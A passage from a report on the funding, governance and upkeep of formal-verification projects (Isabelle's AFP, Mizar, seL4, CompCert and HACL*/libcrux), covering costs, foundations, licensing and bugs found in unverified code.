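Universities have paid for most of this without a budget line for it. The build servers belong to Nipkow's group in Munich. Fabian Huch, the AFP's technical administrator, developed the distributed build system as part of a doctorate, with money from a German research-data programme. Huch defended the thesis in March 2026.

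Nipkow has retired, as has Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's original author. Eberl said in 2025 that the Munich group would close soon and that Wenzel had no institution behind him. Eberl suggested a non-profit funded by companies that use Isabelle in production, but its form was still unclear. The retirements have not stopped the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), which was still adding entries in October 2026. But after more than 20 years, the AFP had no agreed plan for who would host it.

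### Mizar's library and its journal

Mizar, a Polish proof assistant, is older than Isabelle. Andrzej Trybulec started the project in 1973, and it has been based in Białystok since 1976. The Mizar Mathematical Library followed in 1989. According to *The Mizar Project*, the library began with two articles of axioms, one for set theory and one for built-in concepts such as the natural numbers. *The Role of the Mizar Mathematical Library for Interactive Proof Development* (Bancerek, Byliński et al., 2017) calls the decision to build a library the turning point in Mizar's development, because new work could then reuse everything already in it.

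Authors submit articles in Mizar's language with a summary in English. According to the Association of Mizar Users, each article has to pass the Mizar verifier and an automatic review, and the association's library committee reserves the right to edit it. A program then translates the definitions and theorems into English for publication in *Formalized Mathematics*, a quarterly journal founded in 1990. Human refereeing, which *MIZAR in MathWiki* (Naumowicz, 2007) describes as "human judgement what is good and what is not", began only in 2006. The project also introduced a tool that looks for duplicate lemmas.

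Mizar's committee can revise the formal text of an article after publication, whereas anyone who wants to change another person's AFP entry substantially is expected to ask first. Mizar's maintainers treat the articles as parts of one database, and *Enhancement of properties in Mizar* lists reorganizing that database as a regular task. Mizar authors still get a publication in their own name.

### Why newer systems overtook Mizar

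In 2009 Mizar's library was the largest body of formal mathematics in the world. It is still very large by line count. Baanen and colleagues put it at 3.7 million lines and Huch, a year earlier, at 3.18 million, probably because they counted differently. But it has far fewer theorems than Mathlib or the AFP. Huch counted about 67,000 in Mizar (47 lines per theorem), 151,800 in Mathlib (10 lines) and 271,000 in the AFP (16 lines).

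Mizar's growth slowed early. A page at Chalmers, a Swedish university, lists 774 articles in April 2003, or about 55 a year since the library began. Naumowicz reported 985 in November 2007, or about 46 a year since the 2003 count. By 2020 there were 1,385, or about 32 a year since 2007. By comparison, the AFP gained about 100 entries between June 2024 and Eberl's talk in 2025. Article counts don't measure users, however, and the number of Mizar authors rose from about 130 to 198 between 2003 and 2007. New people were evidently still joining then, so Mizar may have suffered more from failing to attract later newcomers to the field than from losing existing users.

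Mizar's growth had already started to slow by the time Trybulec died in 2013, though his death must have hurt the project. The review introduced in 2006 is also an unconvincing cause, because Mathlib's review is stricter and Mathlib grew much faster. The licence may have mattered to companies, but it would hardly have put off academics, who were most of the people formalizing mathematics. An old catalogue entry, Scout Archives' *The Mizar Home Page*, says Mizar was free to download for non-commercial use. Nearly all AFP entries, by contrast, have a licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose.

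Weaker automation is the most likely explanation. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* notes that Mizar has less of it, which fits the long proofs. Some of the gap in lines per theorem must come from differences in language and in what counts as a theorem, but these probably don't explain all of a factor of three or more. A newcomer in 2010 could choose between a bigger library and a system with more automation, and for a new subject the automation was probably worth more. Interviews with people who switched would be better evidence than these counts.

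Isabelle's developers borrowed from Mizar's readable proof style for their own structured proof language, but users who moved to Isabelle could not simply bring Mizar's articles with them. *Progress in the Independent Certification of Mizar Mathematical Library in Isabelle* (2017) reports on work to recheck the library in Isabelle, 28 years after the library was founded. Anyone who funds a large library also takes a risk on the proof assistant it is written in.

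### Separate entries or one library

The AFP's eight editors have handled a volume of material that would overwhelm Mathlib's reviewers. By Huch's and Eberl's figures, the AFP grew by about 900,000 lines between 2024 and 2025, although differences in counting may account for some of that. Mathlib has more than three times as many maintainers and took over two years to add a million lines. AFP authors can choose their own definitions, and nobody has to decide whether these are the best ones for everybody else.

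Running a library like a journal makes the work in it harder to reuse. Almost every project needs general facts that the library lacks, so authors prove them in their own entries, often in a file with a name like `More_List`. The next person who needs these facts must either import an unrelated entry or prove them again. Eberl gives the example that much of the general material that belongs in the entry on multivariate polynomials is scattered over half a dozen entries on other subjects, which import one another. Eberl calls the situation "bad, but not bad enough for anyone to actually clean up the mess."

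This is also the best evidence that publication credit shapes what people do. New entries carry their authors' names and arrive in large numbers, while moving a lemma to its proper place earns almost no credit. Paulson is the main person who regularly does it. Another reason is that few people have permission to change the core library, and they are busy. The editors let people who add substantial material to an existing entry ask to be named as contributors, but that rewards additions more than tidying.

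Most AFP entries are not used by any other entry. When the AFP had 709 entries, the most popular one, on positions in lists, was used by only 22 others, according to the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Statistics*. Some of this is harmless, since a proof about one particular algorithm may not need extending, and the most reusable mathematics is in Isabelle's core library, which these figures leave out. Poor search may also contribute. MacKenzie, Fleuriot and Vaughan (2021), in *An Evaluation of the Archive of Formal Proofs*, surveyed 30 users and found that long-term users were generally satisfied but that search and navigation needed work. The same team later redesigned the website, and Huch (2026), in *Big Math in Interactive Theorem Provers*, developed tools that use similarity search to help with maintenance.

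Definitions are also harder to improve once an entry is in the AFP. Under the rules, authors should add material without changing what is already there and submit a major redesign as a new entry. This protects people who build on the old entry but leaves two versions of the same idea in the archive. Mathlib's maintainers can replace a poor definition everywhere at once, as they did when they separated algebraic structures from orderings.

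Rocq's packages are under even less central control. Together they are much larger than the AFP, according to Eberl, but they contain a lot of duplication and many don't work together. *Reliably Reproducing Machine-Checked Proofs with the Coq Platform* explains that the maintainers of Rocq's main package archive do only minimal reviewing and updating. AFP entries may also overlap, but they all work with the same version of Isabelle, so a user can at least load two of them together and prove that their definitions agree.

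Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, two of Mathlib's leading contributors, have a proposal called "merely true" to send AI-generated pull requests to a separate, looser library instead of Mathlib, according to thequantummilkman.

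## seL4: from a national research laboratory to a membership foundation

The developers of the seL4 microkernel proved it correct in Isabelle, but they keep the proofs outside the AFP and repair them on their own. Companies that build seL4 into cars and defence products have a stake in its upkeep. Mathlib and the AFP mostly lack such commercial users. In 2021 seL4 lost the institution that employed most of its developers.

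### How seL4 separates programs

Linux runs its device drivers, file systems and network code with full control over the machine, so an attacker who finds a bug in any of them may be able to take over the whole machine. A microkernel leaves these to ordinary programs and keeps only a few basic tasks, such as dividing up memory and passing messages. seL4 is a microkernel with about 10,000 lines of C.

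A program can access an object, such as a block of memory or a communication channel, only if it holds a capability, which is a token that gives it certain rights over that object. Suppose a car maker runs braking software and a Linux-based music player on the same processor. If the designers give the music player no capability for the brakes' memory, an attacker who takes over the music player and all of Linux still can't change the braking data, provided the microkernel enforces capabilities correctly.

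### What the team proved

The abstract specification is 4,900 lines of Isabelle that describe what each system call does, but not how. The team proved that the C code, then 8,700 lines, does only what this specification allows. They removed the last `sorry`, which marks a missing proof, on 29 July 2009. The community still celebrates that date as "seL4 day", according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

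The proof has two stages, with an executable specification between them that sets out the microkernel's data structures and algorithms. A program generated the specification's 13,000 lines from a prototype written in Haskell. The first stage showed that the algorithms achieve what the abstract specification describes, and the second showed that the C code implements them faithfully.

About 80% of the first stage went into invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every system call. For example, before seL4 reuses a block of memory, it has to be certain that nothing still refers to the objects in that block. Searching all of memory would take too long. Instead, seL4 keeps a family tree of capabilities and checks whether the capability for the block has any descendants. If it has none, the memory is safe to reuse, for these reasons:

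1. Any capability for an object in the block must be a descendant of the capability for the block. With no descendants, no capabilities for those objects exist.
2. If an object contains references to other objects, some capability for it must exist. The objects in the block therefore contain no references.
3. References come in pairs, so if A refers to B, then B contains a reference that leads back to A. Since the objects in the block contain no references, nothing refers to them.

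The team proved over 150 invariants, and had to show that every possible run of the microkernel preserves each of them.

Later proofs extended this result in both directions. Below the C code, an automatic tool checks that the compiled program matches that code. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) and 64-bit RISC-V as the processors with this proof. On these processors, seL4 users do not have to trust the compiler, unlike lean-zip users.

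The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that, under the security proofs, a program running on seL4 cannot change data without authorisation (integrity), interfere with other programs' access to resources (availability) or learn their information without authorisation (confidentiality). The team proved these properties of the abstract specification, and they carry over to the C code because it does only what the specification allows. The properties also depend on a correct setup. If a designer gives two components write access to each other, the integrity proof offers no protection between them. In some configurations, a verified program sets up the system from a written description of which components may access what.

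### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the rest of the trusted base. The main assumptions are:

- about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, and similar amounts on other processors, are correct;
- about 1,200 lines of boot code leave the microkernel in a proper starting state;
- the hardware works as the model predicts, and the code that manages its caches is correct;
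- devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the microkernel;
- for confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information can leak.

The foundation acknowledges that the last assumption is false. A program can reveal a secret through how long its operations take, and the proof does not cover timing. Most of the proofs also apply to only one processor core, so *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) qualifies the claim that seL4 is the most highly assured system of its kind.

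The foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. A correct proof rules out such defects if its assumptions hold, so this record is mainly evidence that the proof was sound and that the important assumptions usually held. People have found defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code.

Some of these defects are serious. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a bug that had been in all previous versions for 32-bit Arm. A program with the right capabilities could crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. Verified configurations had the bug too, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance works. The next release, 17.0.0, fixed more problems outside the scope of the proofs, and the foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number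 of them. If AI makes it easy to search for such bugs, attackers will look in the unproved parts, so extending the proofs to those parts becomes more important.

### What it cost

The seL4 team reported in 2009 that designing and writing the microkernel took 2.2 person-years, including the Haskell prototype, and that the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into general tools and libraries, and 11 into proofs about seL4 itself. The proof came to 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 23 for every line of C. The team expected a similar microkernel to need only six person-years of proof and eight in total, about twice what a standard cost model predicted for writing seL4 with no assurance.

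At $200,000 per person-year, the guess used earlier for the Mathlib Initiative, the microkernel and its proof cost about $4.4 million, or $500 per line of C. The team compared its effort with an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for software certified to EAL6, a demanding level of the Common Criteria security standard. At that rate, seL4 would have cost $87 million. The comparison probably overstates the savings, since the cost of certification includes documents and outside evaluation that a proof does not replace. But seL4 would still have been cheaper even if the rule of thumb were several times too high.

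Student projects and work on a version for another processor had turned up 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144, many of them typing errors or misreadings of the specification. Some of these mistakes could have crashed the system or opened a security hole.

Changing verified code can be much more expensive than changing ordinary code. The team recorded what several changes cost:

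| Change | Work on the code | Work on the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local optimisations | small | small, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A system call that combines several existing ones | one day | less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | less than 5% of the code | about one person-year |

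Reply capabilities let a program answer a message once, after which they disappear. seL4 creates them as it runs, which broke assumptions about capabilities throughout the proof. Repairing the proof took 17% of the original proof effort. A company that wants a new feature may therefore have to pay far more for the proof than for the code, and its competitors can use the result for free.

### From NICTA to CSIRO

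National ICT Australia (NICTA), a publicly funded research centre, developed seL4 and proved its C code correct between 2005 and 2009. The code and proofs became open source on 29 July 2014. The team, called Trustworthy Systems, later became part of Data61, the digital arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO.

seL4 always had funders besides CSIRO. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's founders, credits US agencies with large investments over the previous six years in *The seL4 Foundation* (2020), a post on his blog, microkerneldude. These agencies, mainly the defence research agency DARPA, paid to extend the proofs and to try seL4 on real vehicles. HENSOLDT Cyber, a company in which Heiser had an interest, paid for verification on RISC-V.

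The team started planning a foundation while it still had CSIRO's support. A post on the seL4 mailing list (2019) announced the plan in October 2019, and the Linux Foundation (2020), a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, launched the seL4 Foundation the following April. *seL4 developers launch open source foundation*, from CSIRO's Data61, names six founding members: Data61, UNSW Sydney, HENSOLDT Cyber, Ghost Locomotion, Cog Systems and DornerWorks.

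One of the main reasons for creating the foundation was to support seL4 over the long term. Organizations that build infrastructure, medical devices or defence systems may need seL4 for decades and are wary of relying on one research group. The founders also wanted users to share drivers and tools instead of building them separately. They wanted a way to split the cost of large proofs, too. Several companies were willing to contribute to proofs for 64-bit Arm and for multicore processors, but most could not justify paying for either on their own.

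### CSIRO withdraws

In 2021, about a year after the foundation's launch, CSIRO decided to wind up Trustworthy Systems. Data61's acting director had previously said that Data61 was "proud to lead" the foundation's creation, according to CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation*.

Heiser has given the most detailed account of what happened next, and is plainly angry with CSIRO. Heiser's *Where is seL4 Heading?* (microkerneldude, 2021) calls CSIRO's commitment "never more than superficial" and says its departure had minimal financial impact because outside funders had paid for all the major developments. But *The seL4 Foundation* (Heiser, 2022), published four months later, describes the withdrawal as a near-death experience.

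Both descriptions make sense if the main danger was losing people. Many team members had job offers within days. UNSW Sydney agreed within a day to support them for half a year, and Heiser thinks the team would otherwise have dispersed completely. The team had already shrunk by almost a third before CSIRO withdrew, from 38 members in January 2020 to 26 in January 2021. By January 2022 it had 22, all at UNSW. By Heiser's count, 13 people stayed through the upheaval, ten moved to other jobs in the seL4 community, ten left the community and nine were new.

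CSIRO's money probably mattered more than Heiser's 2021 post suggests. Between May and July 2021, the seL4 Foundation's *Funding the next big steps for the seL4 project* appealed for donations to move the testing infrastructure to the foundation and pay for maintenance, support and releases. CSIRO had evidently been covering routine costs that project grants did not. Its reasons for leaving are less clear. It may have thought that a mature technology with its own foundation no longer needed a public laboratory. That is only a guess, but anyone who sets up a foundation as insurance runs the risk that the main funder will then feel free to leave.

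The leaders of the verification work founded Proofcraft, a company that sells verification services and now does most of the work on seL4's proofs. Its chief executive is June Andronick, who had led Trustworthy Systems. UNSW kept the research group, which works mainly on systems that run on seL4. The foundation gained members, and its budget grew tenfold, as organizations that relied on seL4 realized they had to help pay for it. Even then, the foundation's budget was only about a quarter of the UNSW group's budget for 2022. The foundation gave seL4 a legal home and a way to collect money, but UNSW's quick decision probably saved the team.

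### Money and technical control

A governing board raises and spends the foundation's money. Each premium member has a seat, and general members elect one representative between them. Associate members, which are non-profits, open-source projects and government bodies, pay nothing and have no vote.

The three founders, Heiser, Andronick and Gerwin Klein (also a co-founder of the AFP), have seats as well. The seL4 Foundation's original proposal, *Key Principles*, would have had Data61's research group appoint three board members. By September 2021 the founders held these seats in their own right, so they kept them when CSIRO left. In 2024 the board extended their terms to March 2030, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Minutes of the 12th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2024).

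A separate technical steering committee decides how seL4 develops. It consists of the original committers, who play the same role as Mathlib's maintainers, and trusted contributors it invites. No company can buy a seat, as microkerneldude explains, whereas RISC-V International gives premium members seats on its technical committee. The board can still influence the technical work considerably by choosing what to fund, because the proofs are so expensive.

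All changes go through public pull requests. Each must pass the tests and the proofs and get approval from at least one committer before it can merge. Membership fees help pay for the servers that rerun the proofs at each code change. When a legitimate change breaks a proof, somebody has to repair the proof, and few people can. Even experts sometimes badly underestimate how much proof work a small change will cause. Mathlib's rule that whoever breaks something has to fix it would keep most outsiders from changing seL4.

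The foundation also sets rules for using the seL4 trademark and publishes which proofs cover which versions and configurations. It does this because anyone may modify the code, and even a seemingly trivial edit can invalidate the proofs. Companies that pay for verified software do not want competitors to sell a modified version as "verified seL4". Members can also become endorsed service providers and get business through the foundation. A mathematics library can offer paying members few benefits of this kind.

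### Leaving the Linux Foundation

The seL4 Foundation has since left the Linux Foundation and become a Swiss association with the legal name seL4 International. Its members previously had to join and pay both organizations, although few had any other interest in the Linux Foundation. seL4 International (2025) blames this requirement for making it harder to recruit and keep members. The Linux Foundation also took 9% of the seL4 Foundation's income. The new association's board adopted these annual fees in November 2025:

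| Member | Old cost, including the Linux Foundation fee | New fee | New fee in dollars (June 2025 rate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premium | $105,000–120,000 | CHF 100,000 | $122,797 |
| General, 5,000 or more employees | $50,000 | CHF 35,000 | $42,979 |
| General, 500–4,999 | $35,000 | CHF 20,000 | $24,559 |
| General, 100–499 | $20,000 | CHF 10,000 | $12,280 |
| General, 21–99 | $8,000 | CHF 4,000 | $4,912 |
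| General, 1–20 | $8,000 | CHF 2,500 | $3,070 |

The old organization is winding down gradually. The seL4 Foundation's *DRAFT Minutes of the 14th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2025) include a 2026 budget for spending the money still held at the Linux Foundation. The budget totals $429,520, including $50,000 in expected income from the annual conference. It allots $144,000 to leadership and coordination, $140,000 to technical and community support, $120,000 to the conference and most of the rest to infrastructure. The new association's membership fees are additional income.

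The foundation originally budgeted for about $359,000 in membership income in 2025, but by November the forecast had fallen to about $250,000. The board also shrank from eight members in October 2022 to six in November 2025. The founders and the general members' representative kept their seats, so the foundation had probably lost two premium members, each paying $100,000 a year.

Apple joined the foundation in 2024, and newer members include MEP, which makes communication systems for air traffic control, and Neutrality, which is building a cloud platform on seL4. But of eight recruits that the foundation announced in 2025 and 2026, five are associate members and pay no fees. These five include Germany's Cyberagentur, a government agency that funds cybersecurity research, and the Australian National University.

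European regulation could give more companies a reason to pay. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will apply in full from December 2027, and products that follow the relevant technical standard will count as compliant. Andronick made three proposals to add formal verification to the draft standard for operating systems as a way to reduce certain security risks. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), all three succeeded, although the standard is not yet final. Without them, makers of verified systems would also have had to produce weaker evidence, such as results from tools that search for memory errors.

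The foundation still depends heavily on its founders. At the first board meeting of seL4 International, the three founders were the only directors. Andronick is chief executive of both the foundation and Proofcraft, which has received contracts from the foundation. Heiser works at UNSW, which has also received contracts. According to the minutes, the founders declare these conflicts of interest and, in some cases, abstain. Some overlap is hard to avoid when so few people can do the work, but it makes the foundation less neutral than its structure suggests.

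### Who paid for the large proofs

The foundation was set up partly to split the cost of large proofs, but membership fees have paid for little of this work. The seL4 Foundation's *Minutes of the 9th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2022) show $176,000 budgeted for smaller verification tasks that year. This included $100,000 to start the C-level proof of the MCS configuration, a version of seL4 that lets critical and less critical real-time tasks share a processor. The three largest projects (MCS as a whole, 64-bit Arm and multicore) had no budget beyond any donations made for them. The board also provisionally budgeted $200,000 for verification in 2023, if income allowed.

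That money never came. The seL4 Foundation's *Minutes of the 11th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2023) budgeted nothing for new verification projects in 2023, apart from $25,000 for automated tests. The budgets for 2025 and 2026 have no line for verification.

Governments provided funding instead. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has paid Proofcraft and UNSW to work on multicore verification. DARPA's PROVERS programme has paid for work on MCS and for proofs that cover more hardware. The NCSC is only an associate member, so it pays no membership fee and has no vote on the board, even though it funds one of the most important proofs.

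The effort to verify more hardware shows how fees and government money can work together. In 2022 David Hardin, the general members' representative, asked the foundation to fund proofs for popular devices such as the Raspberry Pi. According to the seL4 Foundation (2022), the verification framework could not yet handle several platforms with the same type of processor. The board approved a contract for Proofcraft to build automated tests for multiple platforms, and DARPA later paid for the larger job of verifying them. In 2024 Andronick reported in *seL4 Foundation Update* that 15 of the 24 supported Arm platforms had proofs. A year later, Andronick reported that all of them did.

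The large proofs have progressed slowly. In 2022 Proofcraft had funding for only the first part of the 64-bit Arm proof. It finished the functional correctness and security proofs by 2026, six years after the foundation named the 64-bit Arm proof a priority. In 2026 it also proved the MCS configuration correct on RISC-V, and it is now adapting that proof to 64-bit Arm with DARPA funding. The multicore work covers a design in which each core runs its own copy of the microkernel. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules that work to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

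### What still lacks funding

A lack of funding for proofs can delay improvements to seL4. On RISC-V, seL4 does not allow a page of memory to be mapped over an existing mapping, but on other processors it does. The technical committee agreed that disallowing this is better. The seL4 Foundation's *9th Meeting of the seL4 Technical Steering Committee* (2025) records that the change would require substantial verification, which had no source of funding. Some members also wanted to keep a restricted form of remapping. The committee postponed the decision and asked Klein to estimate the cost of the proof.

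The verification roadmap has no entries for boot code, assembly code or cache management, even though the 2026 crash came from an assumption about caches. Nor does it mention extending the binary proof to 64-bit Arm, where users still have to trust their compiler. Researchers are working on protection against timing leaks, but *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, September 2026) still discusses the next steps towards proving that it works.

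In 2011 the team calculated upper limits on how long seL4's operations could take, which matters for systems that must respond within a fixed time. That result has since lapsed. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) explains that the analysis tool and the hardware timings behind it became unusable. In 2023 the board discussed reviving the analysis, and Sillitoe is now rebuilding it for 64-bit RISC-V.

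## CompCert and HACL*: verified code carried on by companies

Users of seL4 on 64-bit Arm still have to trust their compiler, which turns C code into processor instructions. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that it is correct. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built it at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, and a German company, AbsInt, sells it to commercial users. HACL*, a library of verified cryptographic code, also came partly from INRIA. HACL* is free for anyone to use, and Cryspen, a company that one of the library's main developers co-founded, seems to have had more trouble than AbsInt finding something to sell.

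### What CompCert guarantees

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, defines CompCert's guarantee by comparing behaviours. A program's behaviour is what an outsider could observe, namely its inputs and outputs and whether it stops. A program "goes wrong" if it does something the C language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. For a source program S and its compiled version C, the guarantee is:

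*If S cannot go wrong, then every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of S.*

If all behaviours of the source program S meet a requirement, the compiled program C therefore meets it too, and nobody has to prove it again for C. The theorem guarantees nothing if S can go wrong.

The theorem also holds when the compiler reports an error instead of producing code. Leroy points out that a compiler that always failed would count as verified, "although useless". The sorting specification that the empty list could satisfy has the same kind of gap. Only testing can show that CompCert compiles the programs people need.

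CompCert works in 14 passes, each with its own proof. One pass assigns variables to registers, the processor's few fast storage slots. If a program sets a to 1 and prints it, then sets b to 2 and prints that, a and b can share a register because the program never needs both values at once. To prove the pass correct, the team showed that the program before the pass and the program after it stay in step, with the same inputs and outputs. The proof requires variables to match their registers only if the program will still read them, because b's value overwrites a's in the shared register.

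CompCert uses unproved code to assign variables to registers and a small verified program to check the result, because a good assignment is hard to find but easy to check. If the check fails, compilation stops, so a bug in the unproved code can prevent compilation but cannot produce a wrong program.

By 2009, CompCert consisted of 42,000 lines of Rocq and had taken about three person-years. The compiler made up 14% of the lines and its correctness proof 76%, roughly five lines of proof for each line of compiler. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives 50,000 lines and four person-years. The Hasp Project's lecture slides, *Formal Verification of Compilers*, put the totals at around 100,000 lines and six person-years by 2018. Six person-years is less than a third of the effort behind seL4's first proofs, and would cost $1.2 million at the $200,000 per person-year guessed earlier. France's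 national research agency supported the early work.

### Random programs against eleven compilers

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) independently tested what the proof had achieved. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that each do some calculations and print a checksum of their variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug. This works only if each program has a single correct result, so Csmith had to avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard and any dependence on 52 further points where the standard lets compilers choose.

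Over three years, the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 were in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert had bugs too. One test program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to `1 && x`, which is always 0 or 1. When compiled with CompCert 1.6, the program wrongly evaluated this as false. This bug and five like it were in the unproved front end, which simplifies the C code before the verified passes start. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which put no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the resulting code.

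Csmith found optimiser bugs in every other compiler it tested, but none in CompCert's verified passes. After about six CPU-years of testing, the development version of CompCert from early 2011 was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. CompCert optimises less than GCC, which leaves fewer places for bugs, but this can't be the whole explanation, since Csmith found 11 wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM with optimisation switched off. A more serious limitation is that Csmith's test programs contained no floating-point numbers, unions or function pointers, among other things, so they did not test how CompCert handles them.

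Leroy responded by moving some of the code that had caused the front-end bugs into the verified part. According to CompCert's website, the compiler gained a verified parser in 2014, a verified type checker in 2015 and verified handling of bit-fields in 2021. The formal definitions of C and of the processors remain in the trusted base, and Leroy thought they were perhaps its most delicate part.

### Free for research, paid for in products

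INRIA publishes CompCert's source code and proofs, but the public version is not free software. According to CompCert's download page, it may be used only for evaluation, research and education. Commercial users need a licence from AbsInt, which has marketed and supported CompCert since June 2014 under an agreement with INRIA. AbsInt's *Try CompCert now* offers companies a free 30-day trial but lists no prices. The lead developer has stayed in the public sector, and AbsInt's customers pay for support and for the company's own development work. It is unclear how much of the licence revenue goes to INRIA.

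Commercial customers get a somewhat different product. AbsInt numbers its releases separately, and its *CompCert Release 25.04* (2025) lists improvements to Valex, an add-on that only AbsInt supplies. Valex checks the output of the assembler and linker, which CompCert's proof does not cover, so only paying customers benefit from AbsInt's work on this gap. The company has also contributed to the public version, including information that helps programmers debug compiled code.

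AbsInt's most important contribution may be certification. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* reports that CompCert was officially qualified at the beginning of 2026 for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. Makers of critical avionics software must show that the compiled program keeps the properties they established for the source code. They can now cite their use of CompCert as part of that evidence, which was not previously possible with any compiler. CompCert's website calls the qualification "a huge effort" by AbsInt with guidance from Airbus. It came almost 18 years after CompCert's first public release. Academics would have had little reason to do this work because it leads to few papers, whereas AbsInt can expect to sell more licences.

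The licence makes commercial reuse harder. A research group in Grenoble maintains its own version of CompCert under the same non-commercial restriction, so a manufacturer could not simply adopt the group's improvements. Some parts of CompCert are open source, and since 2021 they have had a more permissive licence, the LGPL, that makes them easier to combine with closed-source software. There is little direct evidence of how many users the non-commercial restriction has put off. It probably matters most to open-source projects, which want anyone to be able to build their code for any purpose and can use GCC or LLVM for free.

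### How HACL* spread

HACL* came out of Project Everest, a collaboration between INRIA, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University on verified software for secure communication. Researchers and doctoral students wrote it over many years in F*, a programming language that has built-in support for proofs and uses an automated solver for much of the proving. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that they proved the code uses memory safely and computes what each algorithm's mathematical specification requires. Karthikeyan Bhargavan led the INRIA side and later co-founded Cryspen.

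KaRaMeL translates the F* code into ordinary C, which probably explains much of HACL*'s success. Mozilla added the C files to Firefox in 2017 without its engineers having to learn F*. The Linux kernel, the Tezos blockchain and hashlib, Python's standard module for computing hashes (short fingerprints of data), also use HACL* code. A copy of Python's source hosted by Chromium includes a script that fetches new versions of the HACL* files. Python's developers used the script in October 2025 to fix a memory leak, according to a mirror of the repository at remotebranch.eu. It is unclear whether the leak was in verified code.

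Bhargavan puts HACL* at 245,000 lines of F*, which generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. That is 1.8 lines written for each line generated, while seL4 needed about 23 lines of proof for each line of C. The HACL* ratio is lower partly because one piece of F* code can generate several versions for different processors. But cryptographic code also seems easier to verify than an operating system, since each routine is fairly self-contained and has a published standard to serve as its specification. There seems to be no public total of the person-years spent on HACL*.

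In nine years of use, the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unproved C that come with the generated code, for example on processors that store the bytes of a number in a different order. These lines make up little more than 1% of the C and assembly code.

### Cryspen's search for a business

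Everest had produced code that large organizations relied on, but a research collaboration could not promise them long-term support. According to Cryspen's *About us*, Bhargavan, Franziskus Kiefer and Jonathan Protzenko founded the company in December 2021. An EU grant helped set it up. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, Cryspen would turn the research code into production-quality software and sell long-term service contracts to HACL*'s users.

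A service contract for HACL* must have been hard to sell, because Mozilla and Python's developers already had the code, could update it for free and had engineers to review the C. Cryspen did find work on other products. *Real-World Verification of Software for Cryptographic Applications* (Oliveira, Hülsing and colleagues, 2025) describes work with Cryspen to verify key parts of a product from the security company SandboxAQ. The messaging company Signal has also used Cryspen's tools.

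In June 2026 Cryspen split. *Announcing CE Labs* (Cryspen, 2026) explains that a spin-off under Kiefer, CE Labs, would take over cryptographic engineering, while Cryspen would develop verification tools. Another EU grant funds Cryspen's planned product, Spectrum, which is meant to bring verification into the software that programmers already use. The project description on CORDIS calls formal verification "still too expensive for use in most software projects". Four and a half years after its founding, Cryspen was still relying on public money for its main new product, which suggests that it had not earned enough from its original plan to fund the product itself.

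Cryspen still helped to maintain HACL* in early 2026, according to Bhargavan, but by then it was writing its new algorithms in another library.

### The dispute over libcrux

That library is libcrux, written in Rust. It includes HACL* code translated into Rust, surrounded by unverified code. For ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new standards designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, Cryspen wrote the Rust code directly and used its own tool, hax, to translate it into F* for verification.

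GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) describes a bug that users learned of in late 2025, in an unverified substitute for an instruction that some Arm platforms lack. The substitute passed along the wrong inputs, which corrupted hashes and led to wrong secret keys and invalid signatures.

Nadim Kobeissi's consultancy, Symbolic Software, then looked for more flaws. *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) reported what it found and contrasted this with Cryspen's marketing, which had promised "the highest level of assurance". Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) eventually described 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. In hpke-rs, for instance, a 32-bit counter that was supposed to give each encrypted message a different number returned to zero when it overflowed. Reusing a number can let an attacker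 read or forge messages, but an overflow takes more than four billion messages, so few users were likely to reach it. According to Kobeissi, another bug caused real decryption failures in Signal's protocol.

Bhargavan replied in February 2026 that verification had never meant an absence of bugs. In Bhargavan's experience, bugs repeatedly turn up in the unproved code around verified components, while the large verified components stay free of them. Libcrux had not yet reached version 0.1 and contained both verified and unverified code, with documentation of which was which. Bhargavan wrote that no bugs had been found in the verified code so far.

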